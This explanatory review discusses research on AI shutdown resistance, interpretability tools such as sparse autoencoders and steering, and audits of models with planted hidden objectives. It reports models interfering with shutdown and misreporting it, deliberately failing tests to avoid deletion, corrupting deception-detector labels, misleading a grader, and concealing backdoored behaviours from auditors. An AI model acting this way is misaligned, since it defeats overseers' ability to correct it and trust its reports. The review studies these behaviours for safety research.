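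"Ambiguous instructions" can also become an impossible explanation to refute, because whenever a model disobeys a clear instruction, an investigator can say that the instruction was not clear enough. One commenter on Google DeepMind's article compared the original instruction to telling someone to take a maths quiz but to let go of their pen if anybody tries to take it, which few people would find confusing. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's team answered that the model's situation was more like an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the next key will end the game. A player might well assume that getting round the announcement was part of the puzzle.

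Investigators could settle this by deciding in advance how to measure clarity, for example by asking people or other models which instruction takes priority. Palisade has some evidence of this kind from asking models to repeat their instructions and describe what they had done. Some copied the instruction to allow shutdown correctly, then reported doing the opposite. That makes a simple misreading less likely, although the models gave these accounts only after they had acted.

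### Why the same data leave investigators apart

Bayes' theorem, the arithmetic behind differential diagnosis, also shows how two careful investigators can accept all these results and still disagree. Each multiplies the odds of one explanation over another by how much more probable the result is under the first:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose investigators A and B are considering three possibilities: a model has no tendency towards self-preservation, a weak one that gives way to a clear order, or a strong one that persists despite such an order. Both are interpreting Google DeepMind's finding that the model complied fully when given clear instructions, even when it expected to be wiped. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

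| Self-preservation | Chance of the result | A: before and after | B: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 40% → 56% | 85% → 92% |
| Weak | 0.60 | 40% → 42% | 10% → 8% |
| Strong | 0.04 | 20% → 1% | 5% → 0.3% |

For A, the odds of a weak tendency against none start at 1 and become 1 × (0.60 ÷ 0.80), or 0.75. For B, they start at about 0.12 and become 0.09. Both investigators now nearly rule out a strong tendency. Neither has made a mistake, but A still thinks a weak tendency is about five times as probable as B does. A has even become slightly more confident in a weak tendency, because a strong one is now so much less probable.

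Investigators can also disagree about the likelihoods. Palisade warned models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again once it was shut down. Interference rose substantially in every model it tested. A might consider this rise twice as likely if the models have a weak tendency towards self-preservation as if they don't, which would raise A's odds from 0.75 to 1.5. B might answer that the warning sounds like fiction, and that a permanent shutdown would also prevent the models from ever finishing the task. If B thinks the rise was equally likely either way, B's odds stay the same.

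Better experiments can resolve both kinds of disagreement. Two independent results, each ten times as likely under a weak tendency as under none, would raise A's odds from 0.75 to 75 and B's from 0.09 to about 9, so both would think a weak tendency much more likely than none. The results must be independent. The BlueDot replication makes it more certain that the clearer prompts work, but an investigator who has already counted that finding shouldn't multiply by the same ratio again, because all three possibilities predict that repeating the same test will give much the same answer.

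### Evidence from newer models

Later experiments put models in more varied situations. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents working on software and let the model check whether each request came from its authorised operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply with 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of requests, depending on the set of tasks. In all three sets, the rate was lowest when the message said that the task had been cancelled. We would expect this if the models failed to comply because of a drive to finish the task, since a cancelled task no longer needs finishing.

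The experiment also revealed a fifth explanation, that a model may doubt the request is genuine. On a set of command-line tasks, this was the most common reason models gave for carrying on. Anthropic's Fable 5 always stopped on those tasks when it could check the request, but failed to stop in 23 per cent of separate runs where it could not. Such doubts can be useful against fake requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones that Biyani and colleagues had planted in files.

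In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models workplace tasks with a tempting shortcut that broke the rules. When the researchers blocked the permitted way of finishing, the models used the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4. Adding existential stakes made almost no difference. These results again favour a drive to finish the task as the explanation, but only two of the seven tasks involved avoiding a shutdown.

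The best evidence for some self-preservation comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, who gave 15 models decisions about their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The models resisted or delayed the required step in 26.4 per cent of episodes. The study calls all of this self-preservation, whatever the reason, so the total doesn't reveal a motive. The changes between versions are more informative:

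- When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases in which it cited its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of episodes. Cases in which it cited the task stayed at 12 per cent.
- When the work was safe without the agent, cases citing the task fell to about 6 per cent. Cases citing its own fate did not change.

A drive to finish the task can't easily explain both results. The reasons models give for their behaviour are often unreliable, but here the behaviour changed as those reasons would predict.

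Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differed in whether the agent itself would be affected. In one pair, the agent labelled transcripts for training a deception detector. It passed off deceptive transcripts as honest in 21 per cent of episodes when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7 per cent when it would monitor another agent or a person. In another pair, agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no consequences. The knowledge-test result is weaker evidence, because a model may take the warning about deletion as a request for a low score, as DeepSeek R1 apparently did on its arithmetic test.

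Other agents resisted shutdown for someone else's sake. A coding agent resisted in 10 per cent of episodes when asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory, and in 54 per cent when that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

Suspicion of being tested probably does not explain all of the models' resistance to shutdown. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of non-compliant runs, and in 89 per cent of the non-compliant runs where it had been told in advance to comply. These figures leave out compliant runs, so they don't show whether suspicion led to the non-compliance. Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B called nearly every episode a test and still often resisted, and the researchers take this as a sign that awareness of testing was not the main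 cause. But a model that suspected a test and treated the shutdown as a puzzle would also resist. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is better evidence, because it resisted in 34 per cent of episodes while its reasoning mentioned a test in only 5 per cent.

### The case under the Five Ps

The presenting problem is that some models interfered with a shutdown step during simple maths tasks, sometimes after being explicitly told to allow it. The entries under the other four headings might be as follows, each with an observation that would count against it.

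| Heading | Entry | Evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predisposing | Training that rewards finished tasks | Plausible, but these experiments did not vary the training | A version trained without those rewards interferes as often |
| Precipitating | A notice that shutdown will come before the model can submit its answers | Three models always complied when it came afterwards | Models interfere as often after submitting |
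| Perpetuating | Prompts that leave the order of priorities unclear | Good for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, weaker for codex-mini | Models that state the priorities correctly interfere as often |
| Protective | A clear rule that shutdown comes first | The same three models complied fully | The rule fails in realistic work |

The predisposing entry has the weakest support, although both sides find it plausible. Palisade Research says in *Help keep AI under human control* that current training appears to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. It also concedes that behavioural research mostly shows that a model can do something, and reveals less about when and why. A weak tendency towards self-preservation belongs in the formulation only as a possible second predisposing factor. The *SurvAIval* results make such a tendency more plausible, but they come mostly from newer models in different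 situations.

Based on this formulation, developers could state in every prompt that shutdown takes priority and give the model a way to verify requests. Relying on the prompt alone is not justified, because Palisade found that some models interfered even when the wording was clear.

### What remains in dispute

Palisade and Google DeepMind agree that wording has a large effect and that the maths experiment is not good evidence of a survival drive. In the comments on Google DeepMind's article, people still disagreed about how reassuring this is. One of the researchers distinguished a model that resists because shutdown would spoil its current task from one with a lasting aim to survive. If the goals come from the prompt, the researcher argued, a developer can add a rule that overrides them. A critic replied that a model doesn't need a lasting aim to resist shutdown. Because shutdown gets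 in the way of almost any task, a capable model could work out afresh in every session that it would get in the way of the current one. The critic added that nobody can write a rule for every harmful shortcut a model might find.

Their disagreement depends on whether a general rule would work as well as one that mentions shutdown. The researcher conceded that telling the model to follow the user's intent would probably not have stopped the interference in this experiment, because the model had misjudged what the user wanted. This supports the critic on the practical question, even if the researcher is right about the cause.

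Threatening to delete a model after it has finished its task, without telling it to prioritise shutdown, would help to separate a drive to finish the task from self-preservation. Google DeepMind tested shutdown after the task was complete, but without threatening deletion. It made that threat only alongside an instruction to prioritise shutdown, which could have hidden a weak tendency to resist. A new experiment would keep the original instructions, let the model submit its answers, and then announce either an ordinary restart or the model's permanent deletion. A model driven only to finish the task should not interfere in either case, while one driven by self-preservation should sometimes interfere before a deletion. A third version, in which the shutdown would delete an unrelated program, would test whether the model resists deletions in general. Running all three versions inside recordings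 of real work, with requests the model can verify, would reduce the chance that it mistakes the notice for a puzzle or an attack.

The dispute over lasting aims needs a different experiment, because all the goals in the maths task came from the prompt. Researchers could fine-tune a model to pursue a particular goal, then ask it to shut down before it has finished. If the model still always complied when clearly instructed, the case for relying on such instructions would be much stronger.

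## What can be diagnosed from inside a model?

Developers can record every activation a model computes, so they can look inside the model, as well as at what it writes and does, for the cause of an odd behaviour. In a few cases they have traced a fault to particular training examples, or to an internal pattern that they could strengthen or weaken. Doctors use laboratory tests in a similar way when different diseases produce the same symptoms. But researchers have to work out for themselves what a pattern of activations means, while a blood sugar reading means much the same in every clinic.

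### Features and steering

A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each point in the text the activations in one layer form a list of thousands of numbers. Most of these numbers have no obvious meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of simpler patterns:

activations ≈ constant + (strength 1 × pattern 1) + (strength 2 × pattern 2) + …

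The network may have millions of patterns, called features, but it is trained to use only a few at a time. One feature might be active in French text, for example, and another in sarcastic remarks. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so researchers find out what each one responds to by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Nobody could do this by hand for millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write a label for each feature and score the labels.

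Steering tests what a feature does. Researchers add the pattern to the activations while the model is writing, or subtract it:

new activations = original activations + (steering strength × pattern)

If adding the pattern makes a well-behaved model misbehave, and subtracting it makes a misbehaving model behave, the pattern can influence the behaviour. Adding or subtracting it too strongly turns any model's text into nonsense. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore uses the strength that produces the most misalignment while keeping incoherent replies to at most 10 per cent. This strength varies between model families.

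### A worked case: emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault makes it harmful in unrelated ways, shows how these methods work together. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code, or on bad advice in one of eight fields, such as health, law or car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields did not become misaligned.

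Lessons in bad car maintenance do not mention bank robbery, so the researchers looked for something inside the model that connected the two. They worked in four steps:

1. They recorded the activity of 2.1 million features while the models answered 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen, and kept 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making too many replies incoherent. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models reduced the misalignment.
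4. They read the passages that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. It was also active on prompts in which users ask a chatbot to play such a character to get round its rules. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature ranked only tenth by increase in activity, and another of the ten ranked 573rd, so the features whose activity increased most were not the ones with the strongest effects.

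Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. They think fine-tuning on bad advice makes a malicious character more active, because that is an easy way to make bad advice more likely, but the character also does other harmful things. Two results from OpenAI's o3-mini fit this explanation. After training that rewarded bad answers, the model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its chain of thought. The training also gave it only a score for each answer, which contains far less information than a written example. If a score is enough to make a model broadly harmful, the model probably already had some representation of harmful behaviour.

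#### A warning before the symptoms

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. But the toxic persona feature became clearly more active with 5 per cent bad examples, when the models still scored zero for misalignment.

This could be a false alarm, but the harm may also have been too rare for the test to detect. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to make rare effects of training more visible. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, compared the scores that a model gives each possible next fragment of text before and after fine-tuning, then exaggerated the difference:

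amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad. The model gave a harmful reply to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 attempts, or once in 30 with amplification (α = 0.3). To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful reply, an investigator would need about 30,000 ordinary replies or about 90 amplified ones. Because amplification makes harmful replies more frequent, it can't show how common they are in normal use.

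#### The repair and what it proves

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model again on secure code to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have stopped the wider misalignment without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code. On a wider set of questions, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level even after 180 steps.

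The repair is useful to developers, but it is weak evidence for the persona explanation because it did not act on the feature directly, and almost any account of emergent misalignment would predict that good examples help. The steering experiments are much better evidence, but they also show that the explanation is incomplete. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models had a mix of faults that matched a single feature.

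Some researchers explain emergent misalignment without a persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) favours a persona-like account but describes a rival in which the harm spreads because a model stores features in overlapping patterns. Training that strengthens one feature therefore also strengthens its neighbours. Steering can't easily rule this out, since the toxic persona feature might be one of those neighbours. To test it, researchers could look for features that overlap with the trained fault but have nothing to do with bad characters. If those features also become more active and affect behaviour, the rival account gains support.

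### Which feature caused this reply?

When investigators compare a model before and after training, the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. The comparison is also impossible if they have only the misbehaving model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method OpenAI developed to avoid both problems.

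The investigators start with a prompt that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. For each feature, they ask how much less likely the bad reply would have been if the feature had stayed at its average level. Testing two million features one at a time would take too long, so they estimate the answer:

attribution ≈ (activity above average) × (how much a small increase favours the reply)

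Researchers calculate this estimate for the bad reply and subtract the estimate for the good one. The formula includes both a feature's influence on the reply and its activation, because a feature can be capable of causing a reply without having been active at the time. Similarly, influenza can cause a fever, but it did not cause this patient's fever if the patient doesn't have influenza. The estimate assumes that a feature's effect is proportional to the change in the feature, so it is poor where the effect levels off.

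Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to a model trained on wrong health information, using 35 pairs of good and bad replies, and to a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, using 148 pairs. They steered each model with the top 100 features ranked by attribution and the top 100 ranked by change in activity. In both models, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour.

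The same feature ranked first in both models. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable agreement by 40 per cent, more than any other feature tested. A developer who found this feature active would have good reason to investigate, but could not tell from it alone which of the two faults the model had.

### A feature's name is an interpretation

Dupre la Tour and Mossing called this feature "provocative", but some of their evidence suggested other names. GPT-5 described the passages that activated the feature as long political arguments. The feature promoted words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "evil". When the researchers steered a model with it, GPT-5 described the results as aggressive and incendiary. A developer might ignore this feature if it were labelled "political argument", but stop the model's release if it were labelled "evil".

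A label based on the texts that activate a feature may also fail to predict what the feature does. Wang and colleagues labelled one of their ten strongest features as miscellaneous fiction and another as first-person narrative. Neither label suggests harm, but steering with either feature made GPT-4o misaligned.

Researchers can mistake these labels for real entities, just as psychiatrists can with diagnoses. The label "toxic persona" summarises what a set of passages have in common, but does not establish that the model contains anything like a character. A good test of a label would be to write new passages, some that should activate the feature and some similar ones that should not, and to predict the effect of steering in an unfamiliar task before trying it.

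### Telling apart cases that look alike

Internal evidence is most useful when several explanations predict the same behaviour. A blood test, for example, can show whether a patient is tired because of anaemia or an underactive thyroid. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used internal evidence similarly to study wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer.

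The model might have come to treat the wrong answer as true, worked out the right answer but deliberately given the wrong one, or been prevented by the harmful context from using the right answer. Goel and colleagues found evidence for the third explanation in the model's attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier parts of the text. Features that detected harm interacted with a refusal feature and weakened attention to the correct option. When they suppressed the refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93 per cent.

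Suppressing a refusal feature might also restore the right answers if the model had been withholding them deliberately, so the evidence about attention matters more than the recovery. Under harmful intent, the model was wrong about half the time, which also suggests that it wasn't deliberately withholding answers, since a model that knew the answers and always withheld them would be wrong nearly every time. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and it covers one model and one kind of question.

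Most real incidents would be much harder to explain this precisely. A wrong choice between A and B is a single output that is easy to measure, while a coding agent may take hundreds of steps before it does something odd.

### Putting activations into words

Another group of methods translates activations into ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's activations, such as whether that model recognised that it was being tested. *LatentQA* describes one way to train such an oracle, using activations paired with questions and answers.

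A question can mislead an oracle, much as a leading question can mislead a patient. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question could raise or lower their oracles' scores by 10 per cent. When they asked one oracle about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

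Their own method, the natural language autoencoder, needs no question. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Nobody can look up what an activation really means, so, as Anthropic explains, the researchers count a text as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. They measure this as follows:

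fraction explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

The versions in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. The texts therefore contain much of the information in the activations, but an individual statement can still be false. For example, the text for a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred at several points in the text were also more reliable. The training may also bias the texts, because the researchers first trained the two copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be "thinking about", and only then on reconstruction.

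#### Cases from Anthropic's audits

Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored a tool's result. In one case, a user gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool, which Anthropic had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions required accurate reporting.

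The explanations suggested that the model had calculated 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only as it wrote the final number, which suggests that it had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another and the reply, also showed that the earlier answer influenced the reply more strongly than the tool's answer did. This is good evidence about where the number came from, but weaker evidence about why the model didn't mention the discrepancy, because a model could decide to hide one at the last moment.

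An investigator could read the coding assistant's activations just before it deleted the failing test and again as it wrote its report. If the activations before the deletion repeatedly represented the programmer's likely objection, that would support deliberate concealment. If the objection was represented only during the report, the assistant might have deleted the test out of habit and then omitted the deletion from the report to avoid blame.

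The Claude Mythos Preview system card includes a more incriminating example from the model's training. The task prohibited macros, which are short stored routines, but the model used one and then added a line to the program stating that it had not. According to the autoencoder's explanations, the model was considering how a grader would see the work and treated the line as a way to mislead the grader. None of this reasoning appeared in its visible text. The false line is suspicious even without the explanations, but they suggest that it was meant to deceive the grader.

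#### Editing an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited such explanations to test whether they describe something that affects behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the autoencoder's explanations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random pattern.

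This shows that the explanation described something that influenced the answer. But the effect depended on small details of the prompt, and the behaviour apparently did not recur when the researchers used the public version of the model. Results from an artificial number game also cannot confirm what Mythos Preview was doing with its macro.

The method can also help detect when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. In 10 of 16 evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found internal signs of such recognition in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. In seven of those evaluations, the model never mentioned a test. The signs became more common when the researchers steered the model towards recognising tests, and generally less common when they made the prompts more realistic. The percentages are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly a model suspects it is being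 tested. In the blackmail evaluation, for example, the method found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 fragments of each long reply.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Evidence from inside a model can lead investigators to the training examples that caused a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the autoencoder's explanations referred to Russian well before the first obvious clue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the model represented the language long before switching to it.

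Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and then found such examples in the data. This is strong circumstantial evidence, because they had predicted an unusual error before finding it. A direct test would be to train a version of the model without those examples and see whether it still switched languages.

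Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports such a test on a different fault, in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published training data and intermediate versions. Before its preference training, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it often complied if the request included an instruction about format, such as "no more than 50 words", but still refused without one.

Each example in preference training pairs an accepted reply with a rejected one. Goodfire averaged the difference in activations between complying and refusing replies to 150 harmful prompts. Adding this average difference to the earlier version of the model's activations made it comply too, but only when the request included a format instruction. The researchers then calculated the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected replies in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs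 by how closely they matched the average. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted reply typically complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

Goodfire retrained the model after changing the data in three ways, and tested it on 120 other prompts.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
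| Remove all data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the replies | 84% |

The comparison with removing pairs at random shows that the reduction was not simply an effect of having less data. The result from swapping suggests that many of these pairs had the wrong reply marked as accepted, although the swap slightly reduced the model's mathematics score. None of the changes removed the behaviour completely, so the ranking may have missed some of the responsible examples, or the behaviour may have had another cause as well.

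Goodfire's method cost about $30 in computing time for the full set of training pairs, compared with $500 for a language model that judged each pair. But that excludes the cost of retraining.

### Causal tests for common doubts

Each of these methods can produce a convincing but mistaken explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that one paper calls its account of emergent misalignment "mechanistic" but reports no experiment that alters the features it describes. The account therefore rests on correlation. The table lists common doubts about internal explanations and an experiment that would address each.

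| Doubt | Test |
|---|---|
| The feature accompanies the fault but does not cause it | Suppress the feature in the faulty model and see whether the fault declines |
| The feature can cause the fault but did not do so here | Return it to its average level in the original episode and see whether the bad reply becomes less likely |
| Any strong disturbance would have the same effect | Steer with random patterns of the same size |
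| The feature's name is wrong | Use the name to predict which new texts activate it and what steering does |
| The autoencoder invented the explanation | Edit the explanation, convert it back into activations and check for the predicted change |
| The training examples only resemble the fault | Retrain without them, and compare with removing the same number at random |

Passing the first test does not show that the feature is the original cause. Aspirin lowers a fever without curing the infection, and suppressing a feature could likewise hide a fault that would return in another form. Steering can also push a feature far above any level it reaches in normal use. The second test avoids this by measuring what the feature contributed in the episode under investigation.

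### The methods in December 2026

Researchers have increasingly used these tools for practical investigations. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. One of Nanda's reasons was that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods when Anthropic studied evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet.

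Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions, and investigators need to know what the models were processing when they acted. Lindsey also cites the decline in visible reasoning, noting that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without it much better than earlier Claude models.

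Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use a simpler method than sparse autoencoders. They work with a model's individual neurons, which need no extra training. They found that neurons steer behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing fine-tuned models with the originals, they also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that bad training examples strengthen something already in the model.

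Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who tested these models only by asking them questions might have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers by calculating how small changes there would affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards some of the noisy calculations and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

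Most of these tools need access to a model's weights or activations. Anyone can use them on an open model, and Anthropic has released natural language autoencoders for several open models. Outsiders can't normally record the activations of a commercial model such as Claude or GPT-6, so they must rely on its behaviour or on what the developer publishes.

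## Which finds hidden behaviours more often, questioning a model or inspecting it?

In the largest comparison so far, an AI investigator found hidden behaviours most often with well-designed prompts. Tools for reading activations helped with some models, made no difference with others and sometimes misled the investigator. But researchers had planted all of these behaviours, and those that arise by accident may take different methods to find.

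A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known problem. Because they know the right answer, they can count how often an investigator finds it. Psychiatry has no such known answer, and studies of diagnosis and formulation mostly measure agreement between clinicians.

### The 2025 auditing game

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams of researchers to find a model's hidden objective. In training on human feedback, a second model, called a reward model, usually scores the answers in place of people. Marks and colleagues trained their model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate or answers that recommend films. The model learned to satisfy these biases whether or not doing so helped the user.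 One supposed bias was against answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so hiding the objective was also a way of pursuing it.

Anyone might notice the unwanted chocolate, but it was harder to see what it had in common with a film recommendation at the end of a science answer. A clinician does something similar when trying to explain several complaints by one cause. Three of the four teams succeeded. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, but four teams are too few to show which technique made the difference.

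Human teams can't play the same game twice, so Anthropic later gave it to an AI agent that starts afresh each time. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, which also misleads clinicians. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Much of that gain could come from more attempts, since four independent runs at 13 per cent would include at least one success about 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴).

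The agent's most important tools were those for inspecting the model's internals and a search of the training data. The search's success is less impressive because the data contained documents that researchers had written specifically about the biases. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game, so its success rate elsewhere could be quite different.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. One way of prompting the original model had revealed something about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples, and another had done so in 11.4 per cent. Both almost always failed on the replica after it was trained to resist interrogation. One sparse autoencoder feature was active when the replica recommended films or added needless decimal places, and also when it read the documents about biases.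 This could have helped an investigator connect the behaviours to the documents. But in the original Llama model the same feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry, and nobody tested whether it would have led a team to the objective.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models, because a single model is a narrow test. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

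The researchers trained four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of teaching the model not to admit it. Half of the models learned the behaviour from transcripts in which an assistant showed it, and half from documents that described such an assistant. Many then admitted the behaviour when asked. To prevent this, the researchers trained half of the models on examples of evasive answers, and the other half on both evasive answers and examples of confessions to avoid, which made that half less likely to admit the behaviour.

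The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and was told that each model had a planted behaviour. It could always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tools.

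| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods all get round the model's training as a chat assistant. Text completion gives it plain text to continue, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its reply. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. When models with this behaviour wrote the user's messages, they invented users from Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated staff of different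 AI companies. It identified the behaviour with user sampling and a helper in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, but none of the internal tools helped.

Without a helper, these methods did no better than ordinary chat. The helper wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results, so the wider search seems to have mattered more than the prompting technique. The tools that read activations had no such help and ran on 50 generic questions. The table therefore doesn't compare questioning and inspection on equal terms, and a helper that chose what to inspect might narrow the difference.

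Text completion also had an advantage that it might not have with a real fault. It reached 86.6 per cent on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents about themselves. When given plain text to continue, these models may have reproduced the content of those documents.

The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they make most likely. How useful the tools were depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model.

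| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Average effect of the internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive answers only | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Evasive answers only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Evasive answers and confessions to avoid | Success falls by 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Evasive answers and confessions to avoid | Success falls by 3.8 points |

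These effects almost cancel out, so across all 56 models the internal tools did about as well as ordinary chat. Honesty steering lowers their average. The other four tools average about 39 per cent, slightly better than chat but far below the best outside methods. Even on the models where the internal tools helped most, prompting with a helper did better.

These figures measure how often at least one of the investigator's ten guesses was right, not how often the investigator reached the right conclusion. In clinical terms, the right condition was on the list of possibilities 58 per cent of the time, but the investigator might still have chosen another.

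### Why useful evidence did not always help

Some tools produced accurate clues but did not raise the investigator's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three reasons for it.

The simplest explanation is that the investigator often ignored the tool. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When it could prefill the model's responses, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

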